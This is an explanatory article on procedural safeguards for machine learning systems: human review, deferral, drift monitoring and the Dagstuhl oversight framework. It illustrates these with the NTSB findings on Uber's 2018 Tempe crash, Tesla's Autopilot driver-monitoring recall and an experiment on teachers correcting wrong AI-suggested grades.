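# Procedural safeguards for machine learning systems: human review, monitoring and other controls outside the model

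## What a procedural safeguard is and which uncertainty it deals with

A procedural safeguard is a safety measure that sits outside the core function of a system. Examples from older branches of engineering include inspections, operator training, audits and warning signs. In machine learning, the core function is performed by the learned core, a trained model inside a larger system. Its behaviour comes from data rather than written rules. A radiologist who checks the model's reading of a scan and a hospital team that tracks the model's error rate after release both work outside the learned core. They limit the harm from wrong answers without changing how the model computes them.

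Developers know how often a model will fail only under conditions that resemble their test data. If they knew the failure rate for other conditions too, and could make it low enough, they might not need procedural safeguards. These safeguards exist largely for conditions unlike the test data, which is also why they are hard to evaluate.

### Four families of safety measures

The term "procedural safeguard" comes from safety engineering. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the field's literature and sorts them into four families: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards.

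In inherently safe design, engineers remove a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, they fill an airship with a gas that can't burn instead of adding equipment to keep hydrogen from igniting. Safety reserves are spare strength. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of a bridge with a safety factor of 2, which is calculated to bear twice the greatest load it will meet in use. Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it stops working as intended. For example, a dead man's handle stops a train if the driver falls asleep.

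Procedural safeguards cover what people do around the equipment, such as regularly inspecting a boiler. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering* includes giving workers the authority to halt a process they consider acutely dangerous, and anonymous reporting systems, which make it easier for people to admit mistakes. The procedural category also appears in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), which has a parallel scheme of inherent, passive, active and procedural strategies.

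Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied the four families to trained models. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, then worked them out for applications such as surgical robots and loan decisions. For inherently safe design, they favored models that people can read and input features with a causal link to the outcome. For safety reserves, they proposed training methods that limit how far a model can fall behind the best achievable model under the worst of several possible conditions. For safe fail, they proposed the reject option, in which a model withholds a prediction it cannot make reliably.

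Varshney and Alemzadeh adopted audits, training and posted warnings from general engineering as procedural safeguards, and added interface design and open data. The people who set up machine learning systems are often not specialists, and they can cause harm by choosing the wrong training data or evaluating the model badly. A well-designed interface can guide and warn them. Open data helps outside auditors, who can miss a hazard if they see only the published source code, because a trained model's behaviour depends on its data as much as on its code.

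*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied Varshney's four families to self-driving cars. It described inherently safe AI as far off and concentrated on safe fail and safety margins. When designers cannot remove a hazard from the model, they have to rely more on the other families.

### Risk and epistemic uncertainty

Risk is expected harm when the probabilities of the outcomes are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which leaves the probabilities unknown or only partly known. Hansson illustrates the difference with a gambler at a roulette table, who can calculate the odds, and a guest choosing between two dinner parties, who cannot. Almost every real decision resembles the guest's, and people who treat the probabilities as known have usually chosen to simplify the decision.

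Varshney defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty for events severe enough to count as harm. A badly ranked news story is unwanted but not severe enough to count, while a wrong diagnosis may well be.

Hansson uses an imaginary ship to argue that estimating and reducing a risk is not enough. A builder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and a cost-benefit analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than 1,000 million dollars per expected life saved. Hansson argues that a good engineer would install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. It is hard to see how a calculation could accurately correct for the possibility of its own error.

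Some decision theorists object that probabilities can represent all uncertainty, a position that Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge but do not adopt. The dispute has little practical effect here, because a theorist who assigns a probability to an unforeseen failure still has no failure records to check it against, and so has the same reason to want safeguards. A more serious problem is that Hansson's argument always supports adding another barrier, however many there are already. Barriers also have side effects. Hansson himself cites drivers who went faster or braked later once their cars had better brakes, and a person who checks a usually reliable model may become less careful in a similar way.

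### What empirical risk leaves out

The standard way to train a model deals with risk and leaves much of the epistemic uncertainty untouched. Let X stand for the features of a case, such as a patient's measurements, and Y for the correct label, such as the diagnosis. A model h turns the features x into a prediction h(x), and a loss function L puts a number on the difference between prediction and label. The true risk of the model is its expected loss over all the cases it might meet:

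R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has the full probability distribution of X and Y. Developers have m training examples instead, and they look for the model with the smallest average loss on those examples. That average is the empirical risk:

R̂(h) = (1/m) · Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, m

If the examples come independently from the same distribution as the future cases, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as the number of examples, m, grows. Varshney and Alemzadeh identify three gaps in this reasoning.

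**Training data from another distribution.** The training examples may come from conditions that no longer hold, or from a different population. In an IBM project to predict which employees would resign, the data included people whose contracts required them to stay for a fixed period after IBM bought their company. The contract terms predicted who stayed, but the pattern would not last. The project team found the problem because they had insisted on a model made of readable rules. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) describes a similar problem with a medical imaging system that is trained at a university hospital and then used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans. Training favours accuracy on common cases at the expense of rare ones, so errors rise when the rare cases become common.

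Even a sample from the right distribution has regions with no data. The IBM data might contain one employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody similar. The model will still produce a prediction for that person, but that prediction depends entirely on the model's inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into the chosen type of model. A low average loss elsewhere is no evidence that those assumptions hold for this employee.

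One source of uncertainty is the **small number of real decisions** a model may make. The true risk is an average over unlimited cases, but a clinic may use a model on only 50 patients. If the true error rate is 2% and errors are independent, the clinic should expect one error, but under the binomial distribution it has about an 8% chance of three or more. Its actual error rate would then be at least 6%, even with nothing wrong in the model or the training data. Varshney separates consequential uses such as diagnosis and sentencing (Type A) from low-stakes uses at very large scale, such as choosing the top story on a web portal (Type B). A portal can average over millions of clicks, whereas in Type A uses the decisions are few, the data are often unrepresentative and each error does more harm.

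More data and better training narrow these gaps without closing them. The National Academies committee considered a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, excellent for a learned model, but safety-critical software standards call for failure rates below one in a billion. The committee considered it essentially impossible to reach such rates by statistical learning alone. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) states the theoretical limit: the guarantees of learning theory hold only for inputs from the training distribution, and if a system operates mostly in a region that the training data cover poorly, its error can be arbitrarily large.

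### Why low confidence is a poor trigger for review

An obvious remedy is to let the model answer when it is confident and send the remaining cases to a person. This is called the reject option, and *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) credits Chow with establishing it. It works well for one kind of difficult case, inputs that are ambiguous because the classes overlap. A classifier typically reports low confidence near its decision boundary, the line that separates the inputs it assigns to different classes. Where training data are dense, this boundary runs through the region in which the classes overlap, so low confidence there marks ambiguous cases.

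Where there are no data, the model's inductive bias determines where the boundary lies, so distance from the boundary means very little. Confidence can still rise with that distance. For example, a classifier with a linear score s and a confidence of 1/(1 + exp(−s)) has a confidence of 88% at a point where s = 2. A point ten times as far from the boundary in the same direction has s = 20 and a confidence above 99.9999%, even if no training example was anywhere near it. Similarly, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network that computes a piecewise linear function, almost always give high-confidence predictions far from the training data.

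Recent experiments show the same failure in deferral. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite and other geographic images under increasingly severe disturbances such as cloud and motion blur. On clean data, withholding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest. As the disturbance grew, this gain shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models, withholding predictions lowered accuracy. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found the same tendency on corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a hospital system that had not supplied the training data.

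In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), a study of eye images, moderate blurring did little damage to most deferral methods, while noise did more. However, no model classified images from a camera absent from the training data well enough to make a test of deferral meaningful. Developers can partly correct overconfidence with a training method from Hein and colleagues, which lowers confidence on inputs far from the training data with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

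They cannot verify that they have repaired all of it. A network learns the features its training task requires, and an unfamiliar object may differ from familiar ones only in features the network never learned. The National Academies committee concluded that tests of novelty detectors depend on known novelties being representative of future ones, an assumption nobody can check before deployment. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend manually examining every case with a rare combination of features, whatever the model's confidence. Applying that rule requires a separate test of rarity, such as a count of similar training cases.

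### Where the reject option ends and the human procedure begins

The reject option ends once the model has withheld its answer. Procedure then determines who receives the case, what information they have, how long they may take and whether they can act on their conclusion. Varshney and Alemzadeh discuss the operator's manual prediction under safe fail because it normally follows the model's refusal, but either step can fail separately. For example, a model may correctly refuse to answer and pass the case to someone with no time to read it. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in business workflows, argues that a deferral rate alone cannot establish that a deployment is acceptable, because the result also depends on what happens to the deferred cases.

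The speed of decisions also limits which safeguards are possible. Manual examination suits loan applications, but for decisions made in milliseconds, Varshney and Alemzadeh consider only devices like the dead man's switch feasible, because they bring the operation to a reasonable stop without waiting for human judgement.

### What a procedure can add

A procedural safeguard is useful when it adds something the model lacks. A reviewer who looks at the same inputs as the model and makes the same assumptions will tend to miss the same errors.

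Human review can add information the model lacks. In the IBM project, the expiry of certain contract terms could not be learned from the training data, so someone who knew about the acquisition had to supply it. A clinician may likewise know of a circumstance that was never entered in the patient's electronic record. This benefit disappears if the reviewer sees only the model's score.

A procedural safeguard can also reveal that conditions have changed. Drift is a change after deployment in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them, and it can make a model less accurate. A single wrong output seldom reveals drift, so detecting it requires records of many cases and statistical methods for comparing them over time. The National Academies committee calls for an "outer loop" around systems that operate in changing surroundings, in which people detect and describe what is new, collect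 data on it and retrain the model. Dietterich treats safety as a control problem in which the organisations that build, run and regulate a system act as the controller. He recommends that they count anomalies and near misses, since these can expose a new kind of failure before it does harm. Counting near misses takes care because a system's log may not identify them. If a pedestrian jumps clear of an automated car, the log may show that the car kept the required two metres of separation and record no problem.

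A procedure can also give people time to stop or undo an action. For example, a surgical team can convert a robotic operation to a conventional one, postpone it or restart the machine. This protection can work even if nobody predicted the particular fault, so it is especially valuable under epistemic uncertainty. However, the action must be reversible or slow enough to interrupt.

### The arithmetic of a review step

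None of this guarantees that a human check reduces errors. An override is a reviewer's decision to change or reject what the model proposed, and an override can be mistaken. The net effect depends on three rates:

- e, the model's error rate;
- d, the catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that the check stops;
- f, the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.

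Errors that the reviewer misses make up a share e(1 − d) of all cases. Errors that the reviewer introduces make up (1 − e)f. If the reviewer puts every caught error right, then:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

If e = 2% and f = 1%, the model makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 60% of them corrects 120 and leaves 80, but also spoils 98 of the 9,800 correct outputs. The total is 178 errors, or 1.78%, slightly better than the 2% without review. A reviewer who catches 40% leaves 120 errors and adds the same 98, for a total of 218, or 2.18%, which is worse than no review.

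| Model error rate e | Catch rate d | False override rate f | Missed errors | Introduced errors | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 0.80% | 0.98% | 1.78% |
| 2% | 40% | 1% | 1.20% | 0.98% | 2.18% |
| 0.5% | 60% | 1% | 0.20% | 1.00% | 1.20% |
| 10% | 30% | 1% | 7.00% | 0.90% | 7.90% |

Review lowers the number of errors only when d is greater than f(1 − e)/e. For e = 2% and f = 1%, the reviewer must catch more than 49% of errors. This threshold depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the event to be caught occurs among all the cases checked (here, e). When a model errs in only 0.5% of cases, a reviewer with a 1% false override rate makes things worse even with a perfect catch rate, because the reviewer spoils more correct outputs than there are errors to catch. Improving the model can therefore make a useful check harmful, even if the reviewer's performance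 stays the same.

The count gives all errors equal weight, which safety decisions usually should not do. Suppose a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false override. In the example with a 40% catch rate, 10,000 cases produce 2,000 units of harm without review and 1,298 with it, so review is worthwhile even though it increases the number of errors. If false overrides do more harm than missed errors, review is harder to justify. The formula also assumes that reviewers correct every error they notice. A reviewer who notices 60% of errors but corrects only four-fifths of those has an effective catch rate of 48%, just below the threshold.

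The deeper difficulty is that e and d are unknown in new conditions. Developers measure e on test data. An organisation can measure d with a planted-error test, in which it inserts known errors into a reviewer's work and counts how many the reviewer finds. Both figures describe the conditions of the test. In the last row of the table, a hypothetical change raises the model's error rate to 10% and, because the errors are unfamiliar, lowers the reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 30%. The review still removes about a fifth of the errors, but the final error rate is more than four times the 1.78% the organisation had planned for.

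The catch rate d can also fall while the model stays the same. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough independent checking. Another is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person is asked to approve many mostly harmless actions. Because of these effects, d depends on working conditions as much as on the reviewer's skill, and an organisation that measured it once, with fresh reviewers, may be relying on a figure that no longer holds.

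### The Dagstuhl framework for human oversight

A more recent framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), sets out the conditions on which a good catch rate depends. It grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats human oversight as deliberate work that an organisation assigns to people, who monitor an AI system and intervene when that would reduce harm. This excludes a user who happens to notice a mistake. The framework is partly a response to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

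They separate the task, which may already involve a human user, from its oversight, and divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight acts on single outputs before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight uses aggregate data over days or weeks to change the model, the task or the organisation, as when a developer watches for drift and retrains the model. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, for example through a hospital officer who can order retraining based on patient reports. One person may act in more than one layer, and a person in one layer can pass a problem to another.

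The layers address different gaps in the information available to the model. A real-time reviewer may know something about a particular case that the model's data lacks, but will rarely notice that errors have doubled over a month. A systemic team can detect that trend, but too late to help the patients already affected.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight. Handover means that a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, which requires enough awareness of the situation to do so safely. Error detection means finding inadequate outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy means correcting wrong outputs and leaving good ones unchanged, well enough that the person and system together do better than either would alone. In the review formula, error detection depends on a high d, while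 synergy also needs a low f. An organisation that reports only how many errors its reviewers caught has therefore shown error detection but not synergy.

To monitor successfully, an overseer must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene successfully, they must be able to act, with the necessary authority and skill, and a workable intervention must exist. If each of these five conditions holds in 85% of the cases where the earlier ones held, the overseer stops only about 44% of errors, which is below the 49% threshold in the worked example. An organisation could therefore perform respectably at every step and still run a review that adds errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving overseers responsibility without the means to prevent harm can create an illusion of control and leave them to take the blame for failures that began with designers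 or managers.

The framework was turned into a template for documenting oversight and tried on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This is good evidence that the template helps people find flaws in a plan, but the trials did not measure whether overseers working under such a plan catch more errors.

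## The safety driver in Uber's 2018 test-car crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, was responsible for watching the road and the car's behaviour and for taking control in an emergency. Uber relied on what the Dagstuhl framework calls handover, and Vasquez took over 0.02 seconds before the impact.

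The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents to find their causes, not to assign legal blame. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor logs, footage from a camera facing the driver and records of her phone use.

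### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving software. The software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It assigned each object a class, such as vehicle or bicycle, and predicted the object's path from its class and its past positions.

Two design decisions made the prediction fail. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions, which showed where it was heading. By default, the software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

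| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No object detected yet; speed 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
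| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking delay begins | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; alarm sounds and gradual slowing begins | Looking at the road |
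| 0.02 | Driver's steering switches the software off; speed 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back braking for one second without alerting the driver. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. If the danger remained after the delay, the car braked to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, which left hard braking to the driver.

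Removing the delay alone would probably not have kept the car from hitting Herzberg. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from her when the delay began. If it had started braking then, with deceleration increasing at no more than 5 m/s³, it would still have struck her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. More time was lost in the preceding four seconds, when the sensors had detected her but the software predicted no collision and gave no warning.

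The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver in Vasquez's position would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin braking. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and Herzberg was then within the area that a driver normally scans. In the car's video, she appears only about 2 seconds before impact, which makes the crash look harder to avoid than it was. Investigators who visited the site at the hour of the crash found that the streetlights lit her route well enough and that nothing blocked the view.

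Vasquez's last glance down was not unusual. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. At 45 mph, a car covers more than 500 metres in that time.

### The procedures around the car

Developers expect a system still in development to make errors. Uber relied on several procedures to keep those errors from causing harm, and the NTSB found fault with all of them.

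| Procedure | Arrangement before the crash | NTSB's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Operator monitoring | The driver watched the road with hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake; Uber banned phone use | Uber did not adequately recognise or counter automation complacency |
| Crew size | Two people per car until autumn 2017, then one | The change gave the driver more to do and removed a layer of protection |
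| Review of in-car video | Managers made infrequent checks, usually after someone reported a violation | Uber had the means to check on drivers but rarely used them |
| Risk assessment | No safety division or formal safety plan; the head of operations doubled as safety manager | Uber did not adequately manage the risk from known limits of the software |

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails.

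Before the crew change, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and logged the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then installed a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Besides logging, the second employee had helped watch the road, and their presence had reminded the driver of her duties.

Video checks between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers usually checked footage only after a report, so this count is a poor guide to how many other drivers broke the rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Random checks would have taken little effort. If her other trips resembled this one, checking five random moments would have had about an 87%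 chance of catching her looking down at least once.

The missing risk assessment mattered because the hazard was familiar. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Their training included motorised dummies that simulated these pedestrians. Uber prepared its drivers for a hazard that its path prediction software largely left out. Nobody may have foreseen the exact sequence of changing classifications, but a risk assessment that compared the driver training with the software's design could have revealed this omission.

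Uber also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two radar systems could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. This left Vasquez as the only remaining protection against a wrong prediction. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

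The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB also cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transportation department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

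### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

Uber's arrangement had a weakness that psychologists had described decades earlier. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can expand the human operator's problems instead of eliminating them. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to handle abnormal conditions. The operator must then step in when the situation is hardest, with little recent practice and little time to understand what is happening.

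Citing experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens (quoted in a blog summary of the paper, *Ironies of automation*, 2020). An automatic alarm would therefore have to watch for rare faults, and someone would have to notice when the alarm failed. In Tempe, the alarm depended on the same software that had mispredicted Herzberg's path, so it came too late to help.

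In Mackworth's best-known experiment, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour, although they still caught most of them. Bainbridge's description of sustained monitoring as "impossible" is therefore stronger than this result supports. But a safety driver may meet only one dangerous failure in months of work, so even a modest fall in the catch rate can result in a death.

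This decline in attention after half an hour explains only part of what happened in Tempe. Vasquez was not a diligent observer even at the start, since her phone was streaming a television show from 9:16 p.m., before the car reached a public road.

Complacency built up over many shifts is a better explanation. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting an automated system's failures when failures are rare. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, which was enough to make a driver feel safe. But 73 runs without a crash are far too few to show that the car was safe. Even if we treat those runs as independent, they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a crash rate as high as 4% per run.

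Because of complacency, the catch rate d in the review formula tends to fall along with the model's error rate e. Suppose developers cut e from 2% to 1%, and reviewers, who now see fewer errors, catch 30% of them instead of 60%. Missed errors then fall only from 0.80% of cases to 0.70%.

### Blame and the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator with limited control can take the blame for a failure of the whole system, while the technology keeps its reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

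One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Headlines blamed human error. Operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of a critical water level, and managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish does not claim that operators always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer.

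The operator is therefore most likely to be blamed after a sudden, widely publicised accident in which they could apparently have acted. The Tempe crash met these conditions. News programmes repeatedly showed video of Vasquez looking down. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* reported that an Arizona prosecutor concluded in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the safety driver, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

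The only person charged thus had no say over the software, the crew size or the video checks, although the accident investigation spread responsibility widely. This partly supports Elish, whose concept concerns people with limited control, but Vasquez did control where she looked, which mattered. Uber also faced consequences, as Arizona's governor suspended its tests and the company stopped testing on all public roads for nine months.

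Visual Expert, a commentator's website, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by explaining how badly people supervise automation and then naming the driver's inattention as the probable cause. Both findings can be true, since a lapse can be predictable in general and still avoidable by the person who commits it. Uber had a duty to guard against the lapse because it was predictable, but Vasquez was still bound by the rule against using a phone.

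There is a serious case for holding operators responsible. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job", to watch the road. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, stressed in a separate statement that Vasquez knew about the phone ban. Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way. Penalties can also deter deliberate choices such as streaming a show at work. They do much less to prevent lapses of attention that happen despite a person's best efforts, so deterrence is a stronger argument for penalizing Vasquez than for penalizing a driver who had simply stopped noticing the road.

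How much blame Vasquez deserves also depends on which device she was looking at, which is disputed. Her lawyers said that she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. If so, Uber's own communications were part of the distraction. But Vasquez had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, and the tablet's log has no record of this. Her personal phone was outside the camera's view, so the NTSB relied on her gaze and the streaming records to conclude that she was looking at it.

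### Cameras instead of instructions

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it no longer relied on instructions alone. It put two people in each car and installed a camera that tracked the driver's gaze. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a chime sounded and a supervisor received a report. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Even two hours is much longer than the half-hour in Bainbridge's passage. The NTSB judged that the second operator and the camera began to address the failures of oversight, but it reported no measurements of whether drivers paid more attention.

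Vasquez's final glance away from the road lasted about five seconds, so an alert after five seconds would have made no difference. An alert after three seconds could have brought her eyes back about three seconds before impact, leaving her roughly one second to react before the last point at which, by the NTSB's calculation, braking would have stopped the car.

Monitoring is harder in cars sold to the public, where the driver has no special training and no supervisor. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. For years, Tesla checked attention by measuring whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. AgriNews (2023) reported that some drivers found this test easy to fool. In December 2023, after a two-year investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Tesla agreed to recall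 more than 2 million cars. Tesla disputed the finding that its driver monitoring was defective but issued a software update to strengthen the monitoring. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) records Tesla's conclusion that Autopilot's controls may be insufficient in certain circumstances.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's Autopilot recall had worked, citing 20 crashes. Part of the update took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that in a test with the camera obscured, the agency could find no difference between the updated and older software in when driver warnings began.

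By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the affected cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure whether drivers watch the road. In March 2026, NHTSA moved an investigation of Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system to a stage that typically precedes a potential recall (CNA, *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*). The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more deadly US crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was reportedly on (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

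None of these counts shows whether driver monitoring prevents crashes. That would require comparing crashes per mile driven with the system on, before and after the update, on similar roads. Even then, a lower rate could be due to better driving software rather than more attentive drivers. The NHTSA test is the best evidence on the recall, but it measured only the timing of warnings in one condition, not how drivers responded. The main argument for gaze-tracking cameras is therefore that, unlike a written rule, they can interrupt a long glance away from the road while there is still time to act.

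Robotaxi companies remove the safety driver, so nobody has to watch an uneventful road for hours. Their cars can instead request remote assistance, in which a worker elsewhere looks at the camera images and advises the car on how to proceed. Like the reject option, this helps only if the car detects that it needs help. Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a remote worker to receive the images, understand them and respond. Remote assistance suits a car that has stopped at confusing roadworks much better than one moving at speed on a wrong prediction.

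On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, the regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that they met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A passenger who sees a pedestrian that the software has misjudged cannot steer or brake.

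## Teachers correcting wrong grades from an AI or a person

Experiments can show how often reviewers miss errors and what makes them miss more, because researchers plant the errors and change one feature of the review at a time. An investigation of one crash can only explain why one person missed one error.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece to check a grade that was deliberately wrong. Some teachers read that an AI system had given the grade, and others read that a colleague had. The teachers had everything they needed to find the error on the screen, and unlike the safety driver in Tempe, they had not been watching for hours and did not have to react within seconds.

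### How the experiment measured correction

The researchers registered their plan publicly before the experiment, which made it harder to choose an analysis afterwards to suit the results. Each teacher saw one student exercise from their own subject area with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list showed whether each of the answer's five parts was correct, so a teacher could work out the fair grade by counting. The work deserved 8 in the harsh version, where four parts were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. A computer randomly assigned each teacher one version and one label for the source of the grade, either AI or colleague. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

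The outcome is the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair grade:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

In the harsh version, a teacher who raised the 5 to 8 had a gap of 0, one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1, and one who left it at 5 had a gap of 3.

| Suggested grade | Mean gap, colleague label | Mean gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
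|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label than under the colleague label. This percentage is the difference of 0.30, adjusted for the teachers' counties, subjects and personal characteristics, divided by the average gap under the colleague label. Without the adjustment, the difference is 0.20, or about 14%. Both percentages measure how far off the grades were, not how many teachers missed the error.

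When the grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. But the confidence interval is wide and includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, so the experiment does not rule out that teachers also defer to a lenient AI. A combined analysis did find that the label mattered more for harsh grades, which is some evidence that the two cases differ.

The table shows that even when teachers thought a colleague had given the grade, their average gap was nearly half of the original three-point error for harsh grades and almost two-thirds for lenient ones. This is a larger problem than the AI label, which added only about a tenth of the original error. Some of the remaining gap may come from anchoring, the pull of a number that a person has already seen, and some from teachers who give partial credit or mark by their own standards. The experiment cannot separate these causes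 because no group graded the same exercise without a suggested grade.

### Perceived competence and accountability

After grading, the teachers rated the supposed grader's ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and grasp of the reasons for the grade. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. For harsh grades, perceived ability accounted for 0.22 of the 0.30-point effect, and perceived responsibility for 0.14. These amounts add up to more than 0.30 because the ratings overlap and the researchers estimated each one's contribution separately.

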